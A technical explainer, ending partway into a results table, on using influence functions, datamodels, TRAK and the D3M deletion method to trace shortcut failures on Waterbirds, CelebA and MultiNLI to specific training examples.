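# Finding the training examples behind shortcut failures under distribution shift

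## Shortcut failures and what it means for a training example to cause one

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. Developers usually build one by collecting examples with known labels and adjusting a neural network until its outputs match those labels. The inputs it receives in use often differ systematically from the examples it was trained on. This is called a distribution shift. In a textbook example, most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a network can label them well by using the ground instead of the animal. It then labels a cow on a beach as a camel.

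The animal here is the core feature: it defines the label and keeps predicting it when conditions change. The ground is a shortcut, or spurious feature: it predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions of use, and the model relies on it. (A related failure in systems that act, goal misgeneralization, occurs when a system competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training.)

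Data attribution methods estimate how each training example affects a model's predictions. If they could trace a shortcut failure to particular examples, a developer could repair the training set before releasing the model. Researchers disagree about how to repair it. Some delete the examples that worsen predictions on the failing cases, while others search for the rare counterexamples to the shortcut and give them more weight. Some researchers also doubt that attribution can reveal a shortcut nobody already suspects.

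### Waterbirds, and how an average hides a failure

Much of the evidence comes from one artificial dataset. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs sorted by species and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds in a forest. The bird is the core feature and the background is the shortcut. The last column below gives the test accuracy for each group in a single run of standard training, as measured by Kumar (2026) in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*.

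| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.7% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 57.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 93.6% |

The 4,555 images whose background agrees with the label are the majority examples, and the other 240 are the minority examples. Some papers call the two groups bias-aligned and bias-conflicting.

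Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model parameters θ that minimize the average loss over all n training examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here ℓ measures how badly the model does on input x with label y. Every image has the same weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land together make up 1.2% of what the training procedure minimizes. Worst-group accuracy ignores these proportions. It is the accuracy on whichever group g, defined by label and background together, the model handles worst:

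$$\text{WGA}(\theta) = \min_{g}\; P\big(f_\theta(x) = y \mid \text{group } g\big)$$

The average of the four test accuracies in the table, weighted by the training shares, is 97.0%, while the same model's worst-group accuracy is 57.3%. The gap can be larger. A program that used only the background would score 95.0% on data with this mix, and one that got every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right would score 98.8%. Training accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. The standard model of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

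The failure appears when the proportions change. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of distribution shift, called subpopulation shift, as a change in the groups' shares while the examples within each group stay alike. The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water, and Kumar's 97.0% drops to 85.8% on that mix.

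Reported baselines for standard training on Waterbirds include the 57.3% and 60.0% above, but *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%. A method's gain therefore means little unless its baseline comes from the same experiment.

Studies often use two other datasets alongside Waterbirds. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the usual task is to tell blond from dark hair, with gender as the shortcut. Its smallest group is 1,387 blond men. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, standard training reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is to predict "contradicts" from negation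 words such as "never". The smallest group is 1,521 entailed sentences that contain a negation, and standard training in the same experiments reached 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% on the worst group.

Much larger models trained on general data still have the problem. Roder and Schweighofer tested Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, on Waterbirds without training it on that dataset. Its worst-group accuracy was 70.6%, although they prompted it to ignore the background. *SpurLens* (2025) reports a significant gap between backgrounds for every multimodal language model it examined.

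Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on what the developer wants. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) reviewed 65 papers and found that very few used a formal causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a human would use, or did social harm. The definition above uses the second reason, failure on new data. The training set alone therefore cannot determine which feature is the shortcut. For example, someone who wanted to sort the same photographs by habitat would consider the bird a distraction.

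### Why networks learn the shortcut

A network could fit all 4,795 images by learning to recognize birds. One reason it does not is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions of the input before complicated ones, and often to stop there. Background color and texture are plausibly simpler to pick up than the shape of a bill. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved a strong version of this for networks with one hidden layer. If the classes can be separated along a single direction in the input, the network depends mainly on that direction, no matter how many complex and more robust features are available. They also found that models they trained on Waterbirds depended on a low-dimensional projection of the input.

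The order of learning matters because features learned early hinder the learning of later ones. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), handwritten digits served as a simple spurious feature. The simple features grew faster during training, and accuracy on data without the correlation did not recover with longer training. The theory covers small networks that start from random weights. It only loosely explains the behavior of the image models in most Waterbirds experiments, because those models start from weights already trained on other photographs, and these weights presumably encode both birds and backgrounds.

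The background gives the wrong answer for every minority image, so simplicity does not explain how the network fits them. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) argues that the network memorizes them. A network with enough parameters can reach zero training error in many ways, and according to the paper, training favors solutions that memorize few examples. A network that relies on the background has to memorize only the 240 minority images, while one that relies on the bird may have to memorize more if many birds are small, blurred or odd.

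They tested the idea on 3,000 artificial data points, 90% of them majority examples, in which the core feature had 100 times the noise variance of the shortcut. The training objective gave each group equal total weight. Large models fitted every point and had a worst-group test error of about 55%, while the best smaller model, which could not memorize everything, had 28.5%. Large models lost this disadvantage when the experimenters either replaced the shortcut with noise or made the two groups equal in size. The disadvantage therefore seems to require both the imbalance and the easy shortcut, which are properties of the training set as a whole.

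### Responsibility as the result of retraining

To call a training example responsible for a failure is to make a claim about what would have happened without it. The direct check is a retraining test: train again without the example, or with a different weight on it, and measure what changes. For a set R of examples taken out of the training set S, and a group g on which the model fails, the effect is

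$$\Delta_g(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Acc}_g(S \setminus R)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Acc}_g(S)\big]$$

where Acc_g(S) is the test accuracy on group g of a model trained on S. The expectation runs over the accidents of training, such as the random starting weights and the order of the examples. If Δ is positive, the set R was responsible for some of the failure. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, work with this sense: they look for the training examples that contribute most to worst-group error, remove them and train again.

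Roder and Schweighofer tested the effect of whole groups of images by retraining without them. They trained once on all of Waterbirds and once without the 240 minority images, which make up 5% of the data. Removing those images lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 33.4%. The effect of a single image is much harder to measure. Across five runs on the same full dataset, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, which is probably far more than one image in 4,795 could contribute, so a fair test would need many repetitions for each image. Attribution scores are meant to estimate each image's effect without all that retraining, using gradients or a limited number of trained models.

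### Three meanings of "responsible"

"The images responsible for the failure on waterbirds on land" could refer to different sets: the images whose removal would improve performance on that group, the images that contain the shortcut (the background agrees with the label), or the images with a wrong label.

A training image of a painted bunting in a bamboo forest, labeled "landbird", contains the shortcut and is correctly labeled. Removing it leaves 3,497 other landbirds on land, so the effect on any group should be close to zero. Since 95% of the training set contains the shortcut, knowing that an example contains it gives a developer almost nothing to act on.

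Waterbirds contains some mislabeled images. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found landbirds labeled "waterbird" and attributed the errors to similar species names. The affected species may include the eastern towhee, the western meadowlark and the western wood pewee, which a species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks as waterbirds, though all three are songbirds. Each name contains the letters "tern", and terns are on the list of waterbirds, so a careless text search is a likely cause.

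An eastern towhee labeled "waterbird" and placed in a forest counts as one of the 56 minority images. The background contradicts the label, so the image does not contain the shortcut. Removing the image might help the network classify real waterbirds on land, because the image teaches it that a songbird among trees is a waterbird. Removal might also lower the measured accuracy. The labeling error comes from the species name, so towhees in the test set would carry the same wrong label, and the training image helps the network reproduce it. On a lake, the same towhee counts as a majority example, and correcting its label would make it a counterexample to the shortcut.

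A correctly labeled image that doesn't exhibit the shortcut can also do harm. Suppose a landbird on an ocean background has the outline of a gull. If a network learns from this image to associate the outline with landbirds, it may do worse on gulls in forests, and removing the image would then improve its performance on them. This hypothetical case satisfies the definition.

In real data the categories overlap. Jain and colleagues inspected the images that their method flagged in a CelebA task of telling young faces from old. They found distinctive clusters within the majority groups, with many labeling errors among them. Their example of an error, platinum blond hair marked as gray, appears to concern a separate hair color annotation and not the age label that the network learned.

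It is uncertain how much the wrong labels in Waterbirds contribute to its shortcut failure. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected the labels and also removed images in which the bird was pasted onto a background that already contained birds. Standard training then reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%. They compare this with the 60.0% from 2019, which came from a different training run on the original data. Much of the gain could come from training details, since Roder and Schweighofer obtained 74.9% from standard training. The comparison also does not separate the effect of correcting labels from the effect of removing images.

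The most harmful mistake is confusing a mislabeled example with a rare but correctly labeled one. For a network that classifies by background, an albatross in a forest looks much the same as a towhee in a forest mislabeled "waterbird", because both have a background that suggests "landbird" and a label that says "waterbird". Both produce a high loss, and Jo and colleagues point out that methods that use loss to find minority examples also pick up mislabeled ones. The albatross should be given more weight, while the towhee should be relabeled or removed. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) left Waterbirds out of its experiments with artificial label noise because waterbirds on land make up only 1% of the data, so a larger set of mislabeled examples would be hard to tell from a real group.

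### What a developer can know before deployment

Before deployment, there are no user complaints or records of failures in the field. The developer has the training set, the trained model and some held-out validation data. Attribution also needs a query, which is the example or set of examples whose prediction is to be explained, and this has to come from the held-out data. Jain and colleagues distinguish three settings by where group labels, which record the shortcut feature as well as the class, are available.

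If both the training and validation data have group labels, the developer can count the examples in each group and will notice the 56. The developer then only has to choose a training method that protects small groups.

With group labels on the validation data only, the developer can measure the failure and use the failing validation images as the query, but does not know the training images' groups. Most of the research assumes this setting, because labeling a few hundred images takes much less work than labeling a whole training set. The setting is harder in practice than on Waterbirds, where the validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, because the dataset's makers balanced the backgrounds. They warn that a developer would normally set aside a random part of the training data instead. A random fifth of the data, with the training set's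 mix of birds and backgrounds, would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, so each mistake on those images would change the group's accuracy by about seven points.

Without any group labels, the problem has no general solution. Jain and colleagues note that for any imperfect classifier, one can put all its mistakes in a group of their own, which makes worst-group accuracy zero. So methods for this setting have to assume that the groups of interest have some structure, for example that predictions on them depend on different training images than other predictions do.

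Some methods described as working without group labels still use them to choose settings such as when to stop training. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1% with group labels on the validation set and 40.6% without them. One partial substitute, which requires no group labels, is to choose the model with the best accuracy on its worst class. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets in *Change is Hard* and found that this worked surprisingly well.

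Group labels also require someone to suspect a particular shortcut in advance. Someone has to think of the background before anyone can record it, so even the setting where only validation data has group labels assumes that the developer already knows what kind of failure to look for.

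## How influence functions and datamodels estimate the effect of a training example

Attribution methods estimate each training example's effect on a prediction without retraining the model separately for each one. Influence functions use calculus to find how the trained parameters would change if one example had slightly more weight. Datamodels still require retraining, but on random subsets of the data, so each trained network provides information about every example. TRAK, which Jain and colleagues used on Waterbirds, estimates datamodel coefficients with a version of the influence calculation.

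Each method explains a single number, the model's output f_q on a query q. For a classifier this is usually the margin,

$$f_q = \log\frac{p_q}{1-p_q}$$

where p_q is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With two classes, the margin is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. It also records how close the decision was, which a plain right-or-wrong score would lose.

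The attribution score of training example i for query q estimates the output with the example minus the output without it:

$$\tau_i(q) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[f_q(S)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f_q(S \setminus \{i\})\big]$$

A positive score means that the example raises the output, so removing it should lower the output. A negative score means that the example harms this prediction. The retraining effect Δ has the opposite sign because it measures how much the output rises when the example is removed. Papers use different sign conventions. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives helpful examples positive scores, while Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, measure the change in the query's loss, so a positive number means harm.

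### Changing the weight of one example

Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s, where they served to study how single data points affect an estimate. Koh and Liang adapted them to modern machine learning. Write R(θ) for the average training loss and ℓ_i(θ) for the loss on example i, and suppose that training has found the parameters that minimize R. Now give example i a little extra weight ε:

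$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big[R(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)\big]$$

Setting ε to 0 gives the ordinary model. Setting it to −1/n cancels the example's own term in the average, which is the same as removing the example. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is also zero. Taking that derivative at ε = 0 gives

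$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. By the chain rule, the output on the query changes at the rate −∇f_qᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ_i. Removing the example changes ε by −1/n, and the score has the opposite sign to the effect of removal, so

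$$\tau_i(q) = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f_q^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

If the output is the negative loss on the query, the two minus signs cancel, and the estimated effect is the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient, divided by n.

The training gradient ∇ℓ_i determines how example i changes the parameters during training. It is small for examples the model fits well and large for those it gets wrong. In logistic regression, for instance, its length is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong label.

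The inverse Hessian determines how far this push moves the parameters. A short movement is enough to balance the push in a direction that sharply raises the loss on the other examples, but the parameters move a long way in a direction that those examples hardly constrain. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. They showed its importance with a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left it out, every training 7 appeared to help the classification of a test 7 and every training 1 appeared to harm it, because pixel values are never negative. Including it showed that many of the harmful examples were 7s.

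The query gradient ∇f_q then converts the parameter movement into a change in the query's output. Even a large movement has no effect if that output does not depend on the parameters that moved.

### A regression with ten examples

A small regression shows how these factors treat a shortcut. Nine majority examples have a core feature of 0.5 and a background feature of 1. One minority example has the same core feature of 0.5 and a background feature of −1. The target is 1 for all ten. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimize squared error plus a penalty on large weights, here

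$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{10}(w^\top x_i - 1)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The second derivatives of this total form the matrix

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i x_i^\top + I = \begin{pmatrix} 3.5 & 4 \\ 4 & 11 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the best weights are 1.022 for the core feature and 0.356 for the background. The prediction for a majority example is 0.5 × 1.022 + 0.356 = 0.867. For the minority example it is 0.5 × 1.022 − 0.356 = 0.156, far below the target, because the background counts against it.

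Take the minority example's features as the query. The output is the prediction itself, so its gradient is x_q. The training gradient is −r_i x_i, where r_i is the target minus the prediction for example i. The factor 1/n disappears because A is the Hessian of the total and not of the average. The score becomes

$$\tau_i(q) = \big(x_q^\top A^{-1} x_i\big)\, r_i$$

| | Each majority example | The minority example |
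|---|---|---|
| Error r_i | 0.133 | 0.844 |
| Alignment with the query, x_qᵀA⁻¹x_i | −0.033 | 0.456 |
| Score | −0.0044 | 0.385 |

To first order, each majority example lowers the minority prediction by 0.0044, while the minority example raises it by 0.385, an effect about 87 times as large. The minority example's error is 6.3 times as large as a majority example's, and its alignment with the query is 13.7 times as large.

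The alignment differs so much because the nine majority examples are identical, so each one changes the weights in a direction that the other eight already constrain. One majority example raises both weights by about 0.009. The higher core weight adds 0.0044 to the minority prediction and the higher background weight subtracts 0.0089, so the two effects partly cancel. The minority example raises the core weight by 0.357 and lowers the background weight by 0.206, and both changes increase the prediction. If the identity matrix replaced A⁻¹, the score would ignore the constraint from the other examples, and the ratio between the two kinds of example would be about 11 instead of 87.

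The minority example is also the only one that separates the two features. The majority examples determine only the sum 0.5w₁ + w₂, so any core and background weights that give the same sum fit them equally well. Without the minority example, the penalty determines the split and gives more weight to the background because that feature has larger values. The weights would then be 0.367 for the core and 0.735 for the background, and the minority prediction would be −0.551.

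So removing the minority example really lowers the prediction by 0.707, not by 0.385. The influence function gets the sign right and underestimates the size because it keeps the old Hessian, in which the removed example still provides resistance. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, by Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), compares it with a more careful estimate, the Newton step, which recomputes the Hessian without the removed example. For squared error the Newton step is exact. When only one example goes, it amounts to dividing the score by 1 − h_i, where h_i = x_iᵀA⁻¹x_i is the example's leverage:

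$$\frac{0.385}{1 - 0.456} = 0.707$$

A majority example has a leverage of only 0.1, so its corrected score is −0.0049, close to the original. The first-order formula therefore underestimates the effect of rare examples much more than that of common ones. Adding up scores also causes error, because removing all nine majority examples at once has a much larger effect than the sum of their scores.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also compared the two estimates in logistic regression on normally distributed data with n examples and d parameters. They proved that when d is well below the square root of n, the Newton step's typical error after removing one example is of order d/n², ignoring logarithmic factors, and the influence function's error is larger by a factor of about the square root of d. Practitioners still prefer the influence function for large models because it uses the same inverse Hessian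 for every example, while the Newton step needs a new one for each removal.

Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients, each described by 127 features, to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The data originally included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom were readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who were not readmitted, leaving four children, three of them readmitted. Being a child now predicted readmission in the training data but not in the test data, and the model misclassified many of the test children. For one of these errors, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The child who was not readmitted had a strongly positive influence score, and the other three had strongly negative ones. Inspecting the learned weights would not have singled out the feature for being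 a child, because 14 other features had larger weights.

The harmful examples stand out as clearly as the helpful one in the hospital data, but not in the ten-example regression. Three children carry the hospital shortcut, so each one matters. In Waterbirds, 4,555 images carry the shortcut, and the score for a typical one may be close to zero even if together they cause the failure.

### Approximating the Hessian of a network

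The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a loss with a single lowest point. Neural networks violate this assumption because developers usually stop training before the minimum, and the loss surface can be flat or curve downward in some directions. The inverse Hessian may then not exist or may give a meaningless direction. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the usual fix. It replaces the Hessian H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters and has no downward curvature, and then adds a constant λ to every diagonal entry to guarantee an inverse. This damping term works much like the penalty in ridge regression.

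The Hessian's size is the other obstacle. Jain and colleagues used ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, whose Hessian would have over 100 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix by computing the product of the inverse Hessian and the query gradient iteratively. Their method needs only products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. This gives one vector per query, and scoring each training example then takes one gradient and one dot product.

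Recent methods simplify the matrix itself. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compare several of them on language models:

- GradSim uses the identity matrix, so the score is just the similarity of two compressed gradients.
- TrackStar estimates the curvature from correlations between the entries of those gradients.
- K-FAC builds an approximate Hessian for each layer from two much smaller matrices.

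They also scale the gradients to equal length so that a few unusually large ones do not dominate the ranking. This is a drawback for finding shortcuts, because a large gradient helps identify a counterexample. In the ten-example regression, scaling the gradients after accounting for curvature would give the minority example a score of 1 and each majority example −0.16, reducing the ratio from 87 to about 6. Two methods called "influence functions" can therefore score the same training examples quite differently, whether or not either predicts the result of retraining a deep network.

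### Datamodels

A datamodel makes no assumption about the shape of the loss. Its inventors, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treat training as a black box that takes in a set of examples and returns an output on the query. They then fit a simple function that predicts the output from the list of examples in the set. The function ignores what the examples look like and uses only whether each one is present:

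$$\hat f_q(S') = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \tau_i(q)$$

To estimate the coefficients, they draw m random subsets S₁, …, S_m, each containing a fraction α of the training set. They train a network from scratch on each subset and record its margin on the query. Finally they choose the coefficients that best reproduce the recorded margins, with a penalty that sets many of them to zero:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\tau}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S_j}\tau_i - f_q(S_j)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n}|\tau_i|$$

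The penalty reflects the expectation that a prediction depends on only part of the training data. Without the penalty, and with very many models trained on random halves of a large dataset, an example's coefficient is proportional to the average output of the models trained with it minus the average output of the models trained without it. The coefficient therefore describes the training procedure rather than one trained network. It also describes the effect of adding the example to a random half of the data, which can differ from the effect of removing it from the full set.

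In the ten-example regression, each half-size subset contains five examples, and only two predictions are possible for the minority query. The prediction is 0.200 if the subset includes the minority example and −0.517 if it doesn't. The simplest datamodel that fits every subset exactly gives the minority example a coefficient of 0.717 and all nine majority examples a coefficient of zero. The true effect of removing the minority example is 0.707, so the datamodel's estimate is much closer than the influence function's 0.385. However, the datamodel misses the small harm that each majority example does. Because all subsets have the same size, removing a majority example always means adding another example, and swapping it for an identical one doesn't change the prediction.

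The choice of α affects which examples get weight. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If the subsets are large, each contains plenty of similar photographs, so the output hardly varies and no single photograph gets much weight, even when the group as a whole is important. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out most of the group, so the fit can detect the group's effect and divide it among the members. A prediction that depends on a handful of training images needs larger subsets, because small ones would too often miss all of them. On Waterbirds, a random half of the training set contains about 1,750 landbirds on land and 28 waterbirds on land. The coefficients should probably be tiny for these landbirds and larger for the waterbirds, partly because the landbirds' effect is divided among many more images.

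The method requires a lot of computation. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor. A machine with eight processors could train 40,000 a day, so all 300,000 would take about a week. The same networks can be reused for every query, since each one can produce a margin for any image. Networks that take hours to train would require far more computation.

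*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out that influence scores, like datamodels, approximate the output as a sum over the included examples. Neither kind of score can therefore capture cases where an example matters only when another is absent, as with two duplicates.

### TRAK

TRAK estimates the coefficients of a linear datamodel from far fewer networks. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, start from the observation that attribution works well for logistic regression, and they approximate a network by a logistic regression. Near its trained parameters, a network's margin is roughly a linear function of the parameters:

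$$f(z;\theta) \approx f(z;\theta^*) + \nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^*)^\top(\theta - \theta^*)$$

In this approximation, the gradient of the margin on an image takes the place of the image's features. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Train a network on a random subset of the training set.
2. For the query and for every training example, compute the gradient of the margin with respect to all p parameters. Multiply it by a random matrix with p rows and k columns, where k is far smaller than p. This yields a short vector g of k numbers.
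3. Multiply each training vector by its own transpose to get a k-by-k matrix (an outer product), add these matrices up over the training set, and invert the sum.
4. Compute the product of the query's vector, the inverted matrix and the vector of training example i. Multiply it by 1 − p_i, where p_i is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of example i.
5. Repeat with further networks and average the results.

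For a single network the score is

$$\tau_i(q) = g_q^\top\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j g_j^\top\Big)^{-1} g_i\,(1-p_i)$$

The random multiplication works because the score depends on the gradients only through their dot products, which the multiplication roughly preserves with high probability. It replaces a matrix with millions of rows, which is too large to invert, with one small enough to invert.

The rest follows from the influence function. The loss on a training example is log(1 + e^(−f_i)), and its gradient is −(1 − p_i)∇f_i. Putting this into the influence formula cancels the minus sign and produces the factor 1 − p_i, which plays the same role as the error r_i in the regression. The sum of outer products stands in for the Hessian, just as the sum of x_i x_iᵀ did there. A positive TRAK score therefore also means that the example helps the query. (The formula that Jain and colleagues print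 has the query's confidence in the last factor. That would multiply the scores of all training examples by the same number, and the derivation requires the confidence on the training example.)

Park and colleagues simplified the logistic regression formula in two ways. They weighted every example equally in the sum of outer products, instead of by p_j(1 − p_j) as in the exact Hessian, and they dropped the division by one minus leverage. They report that both changes had little effect in their experiments. But the leverage correction nearly doubled the counterexample's score in the ten-example regression, so omitting it may matter more for rare examples than for typical ones.

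Averaging over networks reduces the variation from random starting weights. Park and colleagues average the factors 1 − p_i separately from the rest of the formula, then multiply the two averages, mainly for numerical stability. They also shrink all scores toward zero and set those smallest in magnitude to exactly zero.

Training on subsets probably helps with shortcut problems in particular. A large network can memorize its whole training set, and then p_i is close to 1 and the factor 1 − p_i is close to zero, even for a counterexample. But a network trained without a particular image of a waterbird on land has not memorized that image, and may well classify it as a landbird. If networks trained without the image gave the correct label a probability of 0.4, and networks trained with it gave 0.99, the average factor would be about 0.3 and the image would keep a substantial score.

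Jain and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on half of the data. This took about as much computation as 50 ordinary training runs, plus one gradient per network for every training and validation image. That is a lot of computation for a large model, but very little compared with 300,000 runs. In tests on CIFAR-10 and a language task, Park and colleagues found that TRAK could match datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

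### From one query to a group

A developer who wants to repair a shortcut cares about all waterbirds on land and not about one photograph. Scores extend to a group G of queries by averaging:

$$\tau_i(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{q \in G}\tau_i(q)$$

Datamodels can be averaged over a group of examples because each datamodel is a sum with one coefficient per training example. The average has the same form and predicts the group's average margin. On Waterbirds, each of the 133 validation images of waterbirds on land yields a list of 4,795 scores, and Jain and colleagues average lists of this kind within each group. The training images with the most negative average scores are those estimated to most harm the model's performance on that group.

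A training example could raise the average margin without improving accuracy, because accuracy changes only when an image's margin crosses zero. For instance, the example might only make correct predictions more confident.

The result also depends heavily on which queries enter the average. For the ten-example regression, the first-order scores are:

| Queries in the average | Score of each majority example | Score of the minority example |
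|---|---|---|
| Minority only | −0.0044 | 0.385 |
| Majority only | 0.0133 | −0.028 |
| Half of each | 0.0044 | 0.178 |
| Nine majority, one minority | 0.0116 | 0.013 |

The minority example slightly lowers the predictions for majority queries, because it reduces the weight on a background that helps them. When scores are averaged over queries in the same proportions as the training set, this harm cancels most of the example's benefit to the minority query, and its score is nearly the same as any majority example's. The majority examples also no longer appear harmful. A developer who lacks group labels and uses a random held-out sample as the query would therefore see about equal scores for all ten training examples.

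## The case for deleting the examples that hurt the worst group

If the validation data has group labels, a developer can score each training example against each group separately, rather than against a random held-out sample. Jain and colleagues' method, Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M), uses these scores to decide which training examples to delete. It needs no group labels on the training set and no change to the training procedure. Its premise is that some examples contribute much more to a failure than others. In *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy*, Zewe quotes Kimia Hamidieh, one of the inventors: "There are specific points in our dataset that are contributing to this bias."

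### From scores to a smaller training set

D3M has four steps:

1. Estimate the TRAK score of every training example for every validation example, and average the scores within each validation group.
2. Combine the group averages into one alignment score per training example, with more weight on the groups that the model handles badly.
3. Delete every training example whose alignment score is negative.
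4. Train a new model on the remaining examples in the ordinary way.

The alignment score of training example i is

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_{g} e^{\beta \ell_g}\,\tau_i(g)}{\sum_{g} e^{\beta \ell_g}}$$

where ℓ_g is the original model's average loss on validation group g. The constant β controls how far the score concentrates on the worst groups. At β = 0 all groups count equally. At a very large β only the worst group counts, which is a poor choice if several groups do badly. Jain and colleagues set β to 1 and did not tune it.

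Suppose that a Waterbirds image strengthens the network's reliance on the background, so that it helps both majority groups and harms both minority groups:

| Validation group | Loss | e^loss | Weight | Image's coefficient | Weight × coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.404 | −0.03 | −0.0121 |
| Landbird on land | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.149 | 0.02 | 0.0030 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.149 | 0.02 | 0.0030 |
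| Landbird on water | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.299 | −0.02 | −0.0060 |

The last column adds up to about −0.012, so D3M deletes the image. The weighting can decide whether an image is deleted. If the same image had no effect on landbirds on water, it would score 0.0025 under equal weights and stay in the training set, but it would score −0.006 under D3M's weights and be deleted.

The cutoff at zero follows from the datamodel, because a sum of scores is largest when it contains no negative terms. In practice the rule deletes slightly too many examples. Two likely reasons are that estimates close to zero often have the wrong sign and that the effects of thousands of deletions do not simply add up. A developer can instead try several numbers of deletions and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

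The cutoff works poorly in the ten-example regression because the nine majority examples are identical and have identical scores, so it must keep or delete them all. Each has a score of −0.0044 for the minority query and 0.0133 for the majority query. With half the squared error as the loss, its alignment score is about 0.003, so D3M deletes nothing and the minority prediction stays at 0.156. A much larger β would make all nine alignment scores negative. Deleting all nine examples would raise the minority prediction to 0.556 but lower the majority prediction from 0.867 to −0.333. Balancing the dataset would delete eight of the nine and give a prediction of 0.333 for both groups. D3M can therefore improve on balancing only where majority examples differ in the harm they do.

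### Results on four tasks

*Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, the version that Jain and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2024, compares D3M with standard training and five other methods. Group resampling balances the training set by drawing examples from each group equally often, and group subsampling does so by discarding examples until all groups are the same size. GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced together with Waterbirds, shifts weight throughout training toward the groups with the highest loss. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a second model with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of a network, using a balanced part of the validation set.

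The tasks are Waterbirds, MultiNLI, CelebA hair color, and CelebA age (young or old, with gender as the shortcut). The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Method | Group labels used | CelebA age | CelebA hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
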